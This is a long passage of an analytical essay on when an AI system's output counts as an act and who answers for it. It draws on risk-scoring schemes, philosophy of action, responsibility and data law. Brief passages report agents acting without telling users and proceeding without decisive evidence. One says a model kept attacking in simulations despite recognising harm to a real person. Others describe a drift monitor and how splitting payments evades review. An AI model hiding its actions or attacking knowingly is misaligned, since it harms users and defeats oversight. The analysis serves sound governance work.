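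Both accounts also have a gate of their own. To count something as an agent, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel require efficacy, the ability to influence an environment, while Dung requires at least minimal goal-directedness. Efficacy is the better gate for outputs, because a program that deleted records at random would have no goal on Dung's account, but the records would still be gone. The Model Context Protocol's labels for tools already include a similar gate. According to docs.rs' *ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for developers, the "destructive" label is meaningful only for a tool that isn't read-only.

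Four of the five cases pass the efficacy gate and so count as acts. Renaming the file is one of them, but its gravity is only 0.01, so hardly anyone needs to look at it. The heating cut is the gravest. The gravity figure excludes autonomy, which the reviewer records separately because it mainly affects who answers for the act. The energy company wrote the rule that cut the heating, whereas nobody told the agent to cancel the booking.

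Multiplying irreversibility by salience gives zero for anything scored as fully reversible, however much it matters. A reviewer who considered only the company's switch, which someone can flip back in a second, would conclude that cutting the heating had no gravity. The irreversibility score therefore has to cover everything that happens while the heating is off.

### If the bank follows the score less closely

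Suppose the bank's loan officers begin to depart from the credit score more often, and the score's efficacy falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The all-must-pass rule gives the same verdict as before, because the score had already failed on autonomy. The average falls to 0.525, which is still high enough for an act. On Dung's comparison, the credit score still ranks above the refund rule and can't be ranked against the other three. The verdict changes only under the gate, from act to advice.

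That seems right, since people at the bank now make more of the decisions. But the applicants have as much to lose as before. Irreversibility times salience is still 0.45 for the credit score, compared with 0.08 for the refund rule, so a reviewer should calculate this product for advice as well. An output that doesn't pass the gate may still need careful accuracy checks.

### Published scoring schemes

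Insurers have a practical reason to put numbers on what agents do, because they have to set a price. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a formula that scores each step an agent takes:

step score = α × (w₁ × reach + w₂ × uncertainty + w₃ × timing + w₄ × attribution)

α is irreversibility. Reach is the number of files, records or outside parties the step affects, scaled from 0 to 1. Attribution is how well the logs would support a claim that the agent caused a loss. The four weights add up to 1 and depend on the field. In finance, attribution gets half the weight because insurers and regulators need to establish responsibility. In coding, reach gets the largest weight because one edit can spread through many systems.

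| Kind of step | Default α |
|---|---|
| Reading, searching or a trial run | 0.00 |
| Writing to a version-controlled file | 0.10 |
| Writing to an unversioned file | 0.60 |
| Deleting with a way to restore | 0.70 |
| Sending an email or other outside message | 0.80 |
| Committed payment | 0.90 |
| Permanent deletion | 1.00 |

Irreversibility works as a gate here because α multiplies everything else, so a step with α = 0 scores zero however wide its reach. For most steps that only read information, a gate on efficacy would give the same result. But a web search that includes a passenger's diagnosis permanently discloses it to the search company, and the search would still score zero by default.

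Xu and colleagues work through a task in which an agent repairs some code that reads dates and then converts a company's live database. Eight of the ten steps only read or check things and score zero. The edit scores 0.081 and the conversion 0.621, from this sum:

0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.621

The average over all ten steps is only 0.07, because the harmless steps dilute the dangerous one. The formula for a whole session therefore adds 60% of the average to 40% of a figure for the worst steps. Using the conversion's 0.621 for that figure gives a session score of 0.29, which another formula turns into a 22% chance of failure.

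Their general rule, however, averages the worst fifth of the steps, here two of the ten. That gives a session score of 0.18 and a chance of failure of about 13%, which is below the example's 15% threshold for automatic intervention. The same ten scores can therefore stop the conversion or let it through, depending on which rule combines them.

The scheme's predictive accuracy is modest so far. On 5,000 recorded coding sessions, its AUC was 0.637, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed session scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 0.5. A simpler model based only on which tools the agent had used reached 0.658. Xu and colleagues prefer their own score because an insurer can explain it to a customer. They estimate losses from written rules and public incidents because insurers have few real claims to learn from.

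Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, score whole agents, so that a bank can decide how thoroughly to test each one:

R = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. Each tool the agent has adds between 0.5 points, for reading internal data, and 5 points, for irreversible changes, with a limit of 20 points for all tools combined. The maximum R is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in Tier 1, which gets the strictest tests. Those that score at least 15.2 but less than 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3.

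Autonomy in this formula means the absence of human review, not the freedom to choose methods. The rule that cut the heating would score the full 5, since nobody reviewed what it did. If its impact is 9 and it has one tool for reversible changes, worth 2.5 points, R is 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 2.5, or 28.0, which is just inside Tier 2. Adding three tools that only look things up would raise R to 28.6 and move the rule into Tier 1. Narayanan and Nagaraj claim to have proved that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier, but their proof shows only that tools add at most 8 points, which isn't enough to reach Tier 2 without a contribution from impact and autonomy.

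More worryingly, multiplying impact by autonomy puts every agent whose actions all need a person's approval in Tier 3. Autonomy is then 1, so even with the highest impact and the highest tool score, R is only 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20, or 14. One of their examples is a credit engine with an impact of 10, an autonomy of 5 and a tool score of 9.5, which gives an R of 33.8. If the bank only added an approval step, R would fall to 9.8. Anthropic's paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, so an approval button that staff always press shouldn't be enough to move a credit engine from the strictest tier to the most lenient.

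Published schemes have used averages too. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has been developing a risk score for AI agents. Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* describes a version that averaged the standard severity score for a software flaw with a score for the agent's risk factors, then adjusted the result for current threats. If both scores run from 0 to 10, a flaw rated 10 in an agent rated 2 would average 6, so a critical flaw would look moderate. OWASP's March 2026 document instead describes an "amplification formulation", in which an agent's traits add to the flaw's severity.

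### Whether it is an act and how much it matters

The main objection to Rashid's list is that it treats two questions as one. Efficacy and autonomy concern whether the system did something, while irreversibility and moral salience concern only how much it matters. Deleting the clinic's holiday photo was an act, though a trivial one, and on this view advice does not become an act, however permanent or important its consequences are.

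The best reply is that Rashid is drawing what he calls a normative boundary, not defining action in general. The boundary marks where people ought to treat an output differently, and that can reasonably depend on the stakes. Many ordinary words combine kind and degree. For example, water on a kitchen floor is a flood only if there's enough of it.

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, offer some support for this from sociology and anthropology. They argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and sometimes to machines, rather than a property inside a system, and that attributing it also settles who is accountable. If calling an output an act is partly a decision to hold somebody to account for it, it makes sense to consider whether the effect is serious enough to justify that. Timaite and Castelle also warn that companies benefit when the public sees a model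 as the agent, because the blame can then shift from the company to the model. A reviewer who calls an output an act should therefore name the people who answer for it.

The reply is a good reason to ask all four questions, but a weaker reason to reduce the answers to a single yes or no. If "act" means an output serious enough to need governing, every other output has to count as advice, including the renamed file and the heating cut. A later reader of the verdict couldn't tell whether "advice" meant that nothing had happened, that nothing important had happened, or that a fixed rule had caused what happened.

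A reviewer can keep both ideas by calling anything that passes the gate an act and reserving Rashid's phrase "delegated executable authority" for acts that pass all four tests. Of the five cases, only the cancelled booking would then qualify for the phrase. The heating cut, though more serious, would be an act that a company carried out through a rule.

### Scores close to the pass mark

A pass mark of 0.5 means an output with an efficacy of 0.51 is an act and one with 0.49 is advice. No reviewer can measure efficacy that finely, and two careful reviewers might well give the same output 0.4 and 0.6.

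The distinction is still useful without a sharp boundary, just as midnight is clearly night even though no exact minute separates evening from night. Dung accepts that agency probably has borderline cases, and holds that this is a problem for an account only if it leaves most cases undecided. Four of the five cases here have an efficacy of 0.1 or 0.9, so only the credit score case is in doubt.

Vague criteria lead to more wrong verdicts under some rules than others. Suppose a reviewer has an independent 10% chance of putting an output on the wrong side of the pass mark for each criterion. If the output truly passes all four tests, the all-must-pass rule has a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of giving the correct verdict, compared with 90% for the gate. If the output truly fails every test, the chance of wrongly calling it an act is 10% under the gate but only one in 10,000 under the all-must-pass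 rule. The all-must-pass rule therefore suits a reviewer who worries more about false alarms than missed acts, and the gate suits a reviewer with the opposite priority.

Narayanan and Nagaraj faced a similar problem when they designed a monitor to detect whether an agent's written reasoning had drifted from an approved baseline. If the bank used a single limit, a strict one would keep taking sound agents offline and a loose one would catch real drift too late, so they use two. Drift above the lower limit triggers a warning, and a person reviews a sample of the agent's reasoning while the agent keeps running. If drift exceeds one and a half times the lower limit, or if the warning lasts too long, the agent goes offline until it has passed its tests again. Most false alarms then lead only to a review, which takes little effort and is easy to reverse.

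A reviewer can treat efficacy in much the same way, by calling anything from 0.4 to 0.6 borderline and using gravity to classify the borderline outputs. The credit score is borderline whether its efficacy is 0.4 or 0.6, and its gravity is 0.45, so the bank should treat it as an act until somebody has measured how often loan officers depart from it. A borderline output with a gravity of 0.05 can stay classed as advice. Reviewers can still misplace outputs near the edges of the band, but an error there matters less because it mostly changes whether somebody takes a second look.

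### One payment of £1,000 or a hundred of £10

An act can also go uncounted when it is split into small pieces. Suppose an agent pays a supplier £1,000 on its own initiative, with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. That is an act under every rule that gives a verdict. If the agent instead sends a hundred payments of £10, each with a salience score of 0.05, the all-must-pass rule classifies every payment as advice, even though the total is still £1,000.

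The gate does better, because every payment still counts as an act. But each has a gravity of only 0.045, compared with 0.54 for the single payment, so reviewers may not look at any of them. Adding up the hundred gravity figures doesn't solve this, because the total for the same loss is 4.5, on a scale that stops at 1. As with the airline's £2 seat fees, the reviewer should add up the effects before scoring them. The payments come to £1,000, which has a salience of 0.6 however many transfers it took.

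The published schemes vary in how well they handle an action split into smaller ones. Narayanan and Nagaraj count the tools an agent has, not the calls it makes, so the tier is the same whether the agent makes one payment or a hundred. An agent therefore can't lower its tier by splitting a payment, but the tier also doesn't show that the payment was split.

In the scheme that Xu and colleagues propose, splitting a payment into smaller ones raises the estimated chance of a loss but can greatly reduce its estimated size, which depends on the largest amount exposed in any single step. Suppose an agent looks things up nine times before paying £1,000, either at once or in a hundred payments of £10. Every payment has a step score of 0.6, and the amount exposed is the amount paid. The estimated chance of a loss is about 11% with one payment and 60% with a hundred, but the estimated size of the loss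 falls from £1,000 to £10. The expected loss therefore drops from about £113 to £6, even though the agent pays the same total.

To add up effects, somebody has to decide which outputs belong together. Payments to the same recipient or under the same instruction are an obvious place to start. The total should also include payments by other agents working for the same principal, since a task can be split between agents as easily as between transfers. This applies even if the agent isn't trying to avoid scrutiny, because a £10 limit on its payment tool would also force it to split a larger payment.

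### Putting different harms on one scale

Timaite and Castelle object more basically that scoring turns "qualities into quantities, difference into magnitude", a phrase they take from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens. They also quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that agency isn't a quantity anyone can measure. Scores of 0.63 and 0.45 suggest that one harm is 1.4 times as grave as the other, but that means very little when the harms are as different in kind as a freezing house and a refused loan.

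Part of this complaint doesn't apply here, because the criteria are used to rate what an output did, not how much agency a system has. Ratings of causal efficacy can also be based on measurable quantities, such as the share of loan decisions that would have been different without the system's output. Moral salience can't be fully measured this way, so a reviewer's rating of 0.9 is mostly a judgement.

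OWASP's document includes a warning about ordinal and interval scales that clarifies the problem. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. An interval scale has equal steps, like degrees of temperature. Averages make sense only when the steps are equal, and nobody has shown that the step in salience from 0.1 to 0.2 equals the step from 0.8 to 0.9.

This can change a verdict. Suppose a second reviewer uses scales on which every score is the square of the first reviewer's, so the pass mark falls from 0.5 to 0.25. On each criterion, the five cases keep the same order and stay on the same side of the pass mark. But the renamed file's average, which was below the pass mark at 0.45, is now above it at 0.33. The renamed file now counts as an act, even though the reviewers differ only in how they number their scales. Under the all-must-pass rule and the gate, no verdict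 changes.

The ranking by gravity needs the same caution. The heating cut is at least as high as every other act on both irreversibility and salience, and higher on at least one, so it ranks as gravest on any numerical scale that preserves the order of those judgements. This is Dung's comparison with two dimensions instead of five. Ranking the credit score above the cancelled booking is less secure. The credit score is higher on salience but the booking is higher on irreversibility, so different numbers for the same judgements could reverse their order. A reviewer who has to choose between them should compare a refused loan with a lost trip directly, without using the figures.

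### What the verdict triggers

Rashid proposes three safeguards for systems whose outputs can become acts: traceability, reversibility and normative containment. Who gets them depends on the rule for combining the four answers. If an output has to pass all four tests before the safeguards apply, the customer whose heating went off gets none of them.

Traceability means people can reconstruct how an act came about. Rashid says they should be able to find out what the user asked, what information the system retrieved, which tool it selected, what permission it used and what changed. Every act should be traceable, however slight, because a log entry is easy to record.

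There is evidence against exempting acts that are easy to undo. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents with tools that could omit some of the relevant records. When the researchers made the action reversible, some of the 13 agents they retested acted more often. The rate rose by 21 to 44 percentage points for four agents in one condition, and by 29 to 38 points for three agents in another. In a third condition, 12 agents acted, and 11 of them told the user in at most half of the runs where they acted. Without a log, users who weren't told might never learn that there was anything to undo.

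A log should also show what the agent failed to check. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) examined ten combinations of model and harness and found that agents may carry on even when the researchers withhold the decisive evidence. The agents reacted more to a conflicting claim from the requester than to missing evidence. If the airline's assistant cancels a booking without opening the fare rules, a reviewer reading the list of what it retrieved will notice the mistake only if they know the fare rules should be there. Even a complete log can't show which of the available evidence the model relied on.

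Rashid's second safeguard, reversibility, means being able to pause, interrupt, roll back or correct an act before the harm becomes permanent. This also depends on good records. Suppose an agent sends a payment and the connection fails before confirmation arrives. Sending it again pays the supplier twice if the first payment went through, but doing nothing leaves the bill unpaid if it didn't. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) argues that when two situations call for different actions but look identical to the agent, extra reasoning can't guarantee the right choice. The remedy is a tool for checking whether the payment arrived.

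Normative containment means setting limits on what a system may do, no matter who asks. Rashid says the system should ask for confirmation before some actions, refer some to a person with more authority, and refuse others. He doesn't tie these responses to scores, but gravity is a reasonable guide for choosing among them. The measures below are suggestions for the four cases that pass the gate.

| Act | Traceability | Reversibility | Containment |
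|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed file | Ordinary log | Version history | None needed |
| Cancelled booking | Request, fare rule and call | Hold the seat for a day | Passenger confirms |
| Credit score | Score, and the loan officer's own reasons | Fresh review on request | Officer looks at other evidence before refusing |
| Heating cut | Version of the rule, and the payment data | Notice before the cut, same-day reconnection | No cut without a person's decision if the customer is frail |

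The limit in the last row works only if the company knows that a customer is frail, and she may never have told it. A notice period would give her time to tell it, and a phone call from a staff member during that period would help more than a letter she might not open.

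## Can a system without intentions act, and whose act is it?

Calling a booking assistant's cancellation an act assumes that software can act. Many philosophers would require an intention, and few people are confident that an airline's booking assistant has any. On that view, if the assistant has none, a reviewer who traces a lost seat to it has explained what happened but still has to identify who acted.

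Suppose a passenger has two flights on Friday, on separate bookings. The morning flight takes her to a job interview, and the evening one takes her on to visit a friend. The friend falls ill, so she types "cancel my Friday flight", and the assistant immediately cancels the morning flight.

### Why acting might require an intention

On the standard view, held by Anscombe and Davidson, an event is an action only if somebody intends it under at least one description. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Alerting the prowler is something the man does, because he meant to flip the switch. If a short circuit had lit the room instead, the prowler would have been just as frightened, but nobody would have alerted him.

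Davidson also held that for an action to be intentional, the person must have a desire and a belief that together justify the action and cause it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. He may also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either desire would justify the trip, but only the desire for a haircut explains it. Davidson held that the difference must be that only this desire caused the trip.

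A person's desire and belief can cause the movement they give him reason to make without making it intentional. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man intentionally. Philosophers have proposed many repairs to the theory, but none has won general agreement.

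A reviewer who applied this theory to the assistant would face both problems. The log might contain a written plan to "cancel the Friday booking", but as in the example of Larry's cream soda, the reason may fit the call without having produced it.

On the standard view, people still acted. Joel Feinberg described an "accordion effect", in which the description of a person's action can stretch to include its consequences. The passenger intentionally sent a message that led to the cancellation, so on this view she may have unintentionally cancelled her own morning flight. The manager intentionally put the assistant into service, which also led to the cancellation. The standard view can therefore treat the cancellation as the act of several people, but it doesn't settle which of them should answer for it.

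### Watches, organisms and language models

A version of the objection based on Kant explains why software would lack intentions. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant compared a watch with a living thing. The wheels of a watch move one another, but they don't make or repair one another, and the watch's purpose comes from the watchmaker. An organism builds and maintains itself from the matter around it. Even a bacterium therefore has the goal of staying alive, which nobody gave it. On this view, a language model is like a watch, however complex it is, because its goals come from its developers and users and it does nothing to maintain itself.

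As a practical test, philosophers who hold this view ask whether a mistake could have been either a slip or deliberate. A clerk who cancels the wrong flight could have done it either way, but they argue that an assistant that does so can only have malfunctioned.

That view was easier to accept a few years ago. In simulations, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking even in conditions where, if asked, it answered that this would harm a real person, which doesn't look much like a slip. A Kantian can reply that the goal still came from its training and instructions. But employees get many of their goals from employers and can still act. The Kantian then has to rely on self-maintenance, such as a bacterium's ability to repair its membrane, and it's hard to see why that should decide whether an assistant can cancel a flight.

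Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on life or consciousness. Sarma argues that an agent must treat some things as forbidden whatever the benefit, and must be able to stop when it is about to do one of them. A pilot whose instruments contradict each other can decide that continuing is impermissible, while an autopilot keeps calculating. Developers commonly compress human preferences into a single score and train language models on it. Sarma concludes that such a model can only trade one value against another, which makes it an instrument rather than an agent.

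The argument moves too quickly from how developers train a model to how the trained model works. Natural selection also favours organisms on one measure, reproductive success, yet it produced people who wouldn't sell their children at any price. A harness can also withhold every cancellation until the passenger agrees, however strongly the model favours going ahead. Sarma would call that a rule and not a norm, because a norm has to cover situations that nobody listed in advance. That is a fair reason to expect trouble in unlisted situations, but the rule still prevents the system from cancelling the passenger's morning flight without her agreement.

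### Acting without an intention

Some philosophers deny that acting requires an intention. Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and their Actions*, argue that to act is to cause an event, which inanimate things can do. When acid dissolves zinc, the acid is the agent. Richard Taylor had objected that it is never "up to" the acid whether the zinc dissolves. Alvarez and Hyman reply that the acid has the power to dissolve zinc even though it can't choose whether to use it. The man who drops the zinc into the acid is a different kind of agent, because he can choose, and choose for a reason. On their account, the assistant cancelled the morning flight whether or not it intended anything.

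They also have a sensible way to date an act whose effects come later. If a queen poisons a king in Elsinore on Tuesday and he dies in Hørsholm on Thursday, then the following week we can say that she killed him last week in Denmark. To be more precise, we have to give the time and place of each event. Similarly, if an assistant sends a cancellation on Tuesday and the airline's system releases the seat on Thursday, the reviewer should record both times.

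The drawback of this account is that almost everything acts. A burst pipe that soaks a patient's letter is an agent, so the term no longer distinguishes software from a pipe. It can also be unclear which thing acted. Alvarez and Hyman doubt that a man who raises his arm also causes the events in his brain that make it rise. They would attribute those events to parts of his body. They suspect that the boundary between a person's agency and that of his parts is vague, and the boundary between a model and its harness is no clearer.

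Other accounts require more than acid has but less than a full intention. Dennett holds that we can appropriately attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. The assistant probably meets this standard, since we can predict many of its calls by assuming that it is trying to carry out the passenger's request. Realists also require internal states that represent the world in the right way, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, it is far from obvious that AI systems have them.

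An account of agency can exclude software without requiring mental states. Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) don't require them, and they count bacteria as agents. But they do require an agent to keep itself going through its metabolism, and they conclude that artificial systems don't yet have even this minimal agency.

Social scientists have a similar dispute about "performative" models and other representations, meaning those that help to shape what they represent. Caliskan, MacKenzie and colleagues (2026) argue against the view that this shaping must rest on human intentions. They argue that a growing share of it happens through devices and networks, with no conscious understanding at the point of action.

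Rashid doesn't need any of these theories to be true. He uses "act" for a change in the world that somebody should have to answer for. A reviewer could replace "act" with "executed change" and still ask how far the change reached, whether anyone could undo it and whom it hurt. Autonomy is harder to translate because choosing the means sounds like something only a mind can do, but the reviewer can still ask what the instruction left open and what settled it. For example, "Cancel my Friday flight" could have referred to either of two bookings, and the model's call specified one of them.

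A company that says its assistant only gives advice also gets less help from the objection than it might expect. Advising is itself an act, so if a system without intentions can't act, it can't advise anyone either.

### Austin's distinction and why he gave it up

Austin (1962), in *How to Do Things with Words*, began with sentences that look like statements but don't describe anything. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet, not reporting one. Austin called such utterances performatives, and called true-or-false statements constatives. A performative isn't true or false, but it can fail in other ways. A bet generally fails if nobody accepts it, and naming a ship fails if the speaker wasn't appointed to name it.

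Austin denied that a performative, such as a promise, reports an inward act. In Euripides' *Hippolytus*, the hero says that his tongue swore an oath but his heart did not. Austin thought this reasoning gave people an excuse to break their word. Someone who promises without meaning to keep the promise has acted in bad faith but still promised. This weakens the claim that an assistant's words can't commit anybody because there is no intention behind them. It doesn't refute the claim, because Austin was writing about people and also thought that a speaker must generally be serious.

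Lawyers already had a similar distinction. In a deed, the operative clauses carry out the transfer, and the rest recites the circumstances. Austin had also heard that American courts admitted reports of performative utterances, despite the usual rule against hearsay, because they treated them as reports of something the person did. In the assistant's log, the cancellation call resembles an operative clause, while the messages around it mostly recite the circumstances.

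Austin's distinction between performatives and constatives broke down when he tried to make it exact. Performatives turned out to depend on the facts. A cricket umpire who calls "Over", for example, should have counted the balls correctly. Statements could also fail as performatives do. If John has no children, the statement that all John's children are bald seems void rather than false.

Grammar didn't provide a test either. Austin considered listing performative verbs, but "I am sorry" can be an apology, a description of a feeling or both. "I state that" was a harder case. Saying it performs the act of stating, so it belongs on the list, but what the speaker says is still true or false. Stating a fact is therefore also an act.

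Austin replaced the two classes of utterance with locutionary, illocutionary and perlocutionary acts, a scheme that has become almost canonical, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012). Even a locutionary act takes more than making the right sounds. A monkey that makes a noise like "go" hasn't performed one, and neither has someone who reads a Latin sentence aloud without understanding it. Sceptics about language models would put the assistant in the same position as the reader of Latin.

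Somebody may understand "It is going to charge" without knowing whether the speaker is warning them or making a remark, because the meaning of the words doesn't determine the illocutionary act. Getting the listener to run would be a perlocutionary act.

### What is left of the line between advice and action

If all speech does something, we can't separate advice from action by distinguishing saying from doing. Rashid's criteria instead depend on what an output changes and how.

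Although a tool call looks like an order, it doesn't depend on a hearer who understands it and can disobey. The reservation software just executes it. A tool call is more like putting a coin into a betting machine, which was Austin's example of betting without words. The collapse of his distinction between two kinds of utterance therefore doesn't undermine the criteria for executed changes.

The coin works only because the racecourse set up the machine to accept it. Some legal theorists argue that an AI system can draft a judgment but can't give one, because it lacks a judge's authority. Cancelling a booking also requires a kind of authority, which the airline has provided by arranging for calls that arrive through its harness to cancel bookings. If the assistant typed "cancel_reservation" into the chat window instead, that wouldn't cancel the booking.

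Promises are a harder case, because they can change what people owe each other without a tool call. Suppose the assistant writes "I have approved your £200 refund" but doesn't call any tools. If the law requires the airline to honour what its assistant tells customers, it now owes the passenger £200, without her having to decide anything. A reviewer who looks only for tool calls will miss this change. The causal test can include it if debts and permissions count as things outside the system, and they should, because people rely on them.

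### When nobody seems responsible

Agreeing that cancelling the morning flight was an act doesn't settle who is responsible for it. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine learns, there may be nobody who is responsible for what it does. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, describes a responsibility gap as a situation in which people would normally look for someone to hold responsible but no candidate is appropriate, usually because no human controlled the event or could have predicted it. Better records wouldn't close such a gap, because there is no responsible person to identify.

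Matthias imagined a lift that learns from traffic in an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale, so nobody at the company could have predicted this. Critics reply that some such cases are just accidents, and that in others the manufacturer could have tested more.

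People also disagree about real cases. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg. Many philosophers saw a responsibility gap, while others denied there was one. The human driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The conviction shows that courts can hold someone responsible for a death, but it doesn't settle whether the driver was the right person or the only one responsible.

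Even if the airline neither chose nor foresaw the loss of this passenger's morning flight, it could have foreseen mistakes of this kind. Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 cancellation requests a month, 2% of them don't specify which of two flights the passenger means, and it picks the wrong one in a tenth of those cases. It will then cancel 200 wrong flights a month. The airline could have estimated that number in advance, though not which passengers would be affected, and a question such as "Do you mean the 9.10 or the 18.40?" would have prevented most of the errors.

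So there is no real gap in responsibility in the passenger's case. A gap is more plausible when a system makes a kind of mistake that nobody had reason to expect. Even then, the airline may have to answer for letting the assistant cancel flights without asking.

### Who owes the passenger an apology?

After the mistake, the assistant might write, "I'm so sorry. I promise to get your seat back." Löhr argues that messages like this create a separate "speech act responsibility gap". A promise gives a particular person the right to hold the speaker to it, and an assertion similarly commits the speaker to the hearer. In one of his examples, a future home assistant tells a user in Amsterdam that a film starts at 8 p.m., but the time is for Hong Kong. The assistant promises to be more careful. Somebody seems to owe the user the truth, but the machine doesn't seem able to owe anything.

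Several philosophers treat a chatbot as a proxy that speaks for its owner, much as a spokesperson speaks for a city council, so the owner takes on the commitment. Löhr rejects this because he thinks people can't make sense of these conversations without attributing commitments to the chatbot itself. He concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or people need to broaden the concept of responsibility to include them, and he prefers the second option.

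For the passenger's lost seat, the proxy view seems better. The assistant has no money to buy her another ticket, so a promise that only the assistant has to keep is worth very little to her. She will naturally complain to the assistant that it told her something false, and it should keep track of what it said, but keeping track of commitments is different from fulfilling them. Löhr's argument is more persuasive for promises that the owner couldn't easily keep in the chatbot's place, such as a companion chatbot's promise to be more patient tomorrow.

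### Control, causation and knowledge

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, gives a general definition of responsibility for an outcome, with three conditions:

1. The agent had control over the action.
2. The action caused the outcome.
3. The agent believed that a different action would have let it avoid being responsible for the outcome.

For AI systems, Beckers avoids the debate over free will by treating a system as in control of any action that results from its program operating correctly. If the assistant selects the evening flight for cancellation but a network fault changes the booking number, it had no control over the cancellation of the morning flight. It did have control if it guessed the wrong flight while its software was working normally.

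The plain counterfactual test fails when there is more than one sufficient cause, as when two agents send the same cancellation at once. Beckers discusses two snipers whose bullets pierce a victim's heart at the same moment. A better test, like the one Hart and Honoré used, counts a shot as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that guarantees the death and would no longer guarantee it without that shot. Each shot passes because it is enough by itself, and each agent's call passes for the same reason. Beckers refines this test to handle indirect causes, which matter here because the airline's decisions affect a booking only through what the assistant does.

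The third condition depends on the agent's own estimates. Suppose the model puts a 55% probability on the passenger meaning the morning flight and 45% on the evening one. By its own estimate, cancelling the morning flight has a 45% chance of depriving her of a trip she wants. Asking her which flight she meant would reduce that chance to almost zero. If a model's probabilities count as beliefs, the assistant meets all three conditions and is responsible for the loss.

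That doesn't mean it deserves blame. Beckers treats responsibility as a weaker notion that comes before blame, and wants a definition that AI systems can use when they choose what to do. He also sets aside responsibility that comes with a role, such as a captain's responsibility for everything that happens on the ship. An airline's responsibility for its assistant may partly be of this kind.

The same conditions can apply to the people and companies involved:

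| Who | Action | Did it cause the loss? | Did they know of a better option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Sent an ambiguous request | Yes | Only if she remembered that she had two bookings |
| Airline | Let cancellations run without confirmation | Yes, if she would have noticed the wrong flight on a confirmation screen | Yes |
| Model's developer | Released a model that guesses when it could ask | Probably | Probably, though it may not have known how the airline would use the model |
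| Assistant | Cancelled the morning flight | Yes | Yes, if its probabilities count as beliefs |

More than one of them can be responsible, as both snipers are. The airline is therefore no less responsible just because the developer could also have done better.

In an earlier definition by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, the third condition is instead that the agent failed to minimise the probability of causing the outcome itself. Suppose the assistant gets 2% of requests wrong, and its only alternative is to transfer the passenger to a call centre that gets 5% wrong. If it transfers her, it won't directly cause a mistake, but a mistake becomes more likely. Beckers gives priority to reducing the probability of the bad outcome, so the assistant can't avoid responsibility by sending her to worse help.

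### Acting on someone else's authority

A person who uses an agent may also be lending it her own authority. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that an authorised delegate needs no entitlement of its own, because the principal exercises her own entitlement through it. They compare an AI agent to someone who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't, and to a web browser. They want to stop websites from blocking agents that people have authorised, but their argument also bears on whose act a tool call is.

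The two comparisons lead to different conclusions when the agent makes a mistake. If the agent is like a browser, the wrong cancellation is the passenger's own mistake, much as if she had clicked the wrong button. A human delegate, however, can go beyond what the principal authorised, and Pattison and colleagues accept that an AI agent wrongs its principal when it does the same. The assistant is more like the human delegate here, because it had to interpret her request.

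It matters whose booking the assistant cancelled. Both Friday bookings belonged to the passenger, so the assistant did something she had the right to do herself but hadn't asked for. If it had cancelled a stranger's flight, it couldn't have been exercising her authority, because she had none over that booking. Its power to cancel that flight would have come entirely from the airline.

Responsibility for the mistake also depends on whose assistant made it. The airline's assistant acts for the airline even while serving the passenger, because the airline wrote its instructions, connected its tools and can switch it off. The airline should therefore answer to her for the mistake, even if it can recover some of the cost from the model's developer. If she had instead sent her own agent to the airline's website and it had selected the wrong flight, the airline would only have carried out a request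 made on her behalf. Her complaint would then be against the agent's supplier, unless the website had misled the agent.

Pattison and colleagues want agents to identify themselves and the principals who authorised them, except on services that people can use anonymously. That would help when two agents deal with each other. Suppose the passenger tells her own agent to cancel the evening flight, and it asks the airline's assistant to "cancel her Friday flight". The airline's assistant picks the morning one. Her agent left out the word "evening", and the airline's assistant guessed when it could have asked. She would need both agents' logs to show this, and the airline holds one of them.

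## How courts and regulators separate advice from decisions

Judges and regulators apply rules written for particular subjects, such as credit, hiring and medicine. If the passenger sued the airline over her morning flight, the judge wouldn't assess the cancellation by Rashid's four criteria. Several of the existing rules depend on whether software made a decision or only helped a person make one, and companies have often defended themselves by saying theirs only helped.

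### A credit score can be a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. A company may still make such a decision about a person if a contract with her requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, she can give her point of view, contest the outcome and ask for a human to step in.

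The article looks easy to avoid if one company calculates a score and an employee of another reads it before refusing a loan, because a person then appears to have made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender negative information about a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked what data SCHUFA held about her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers made the actual decisions.

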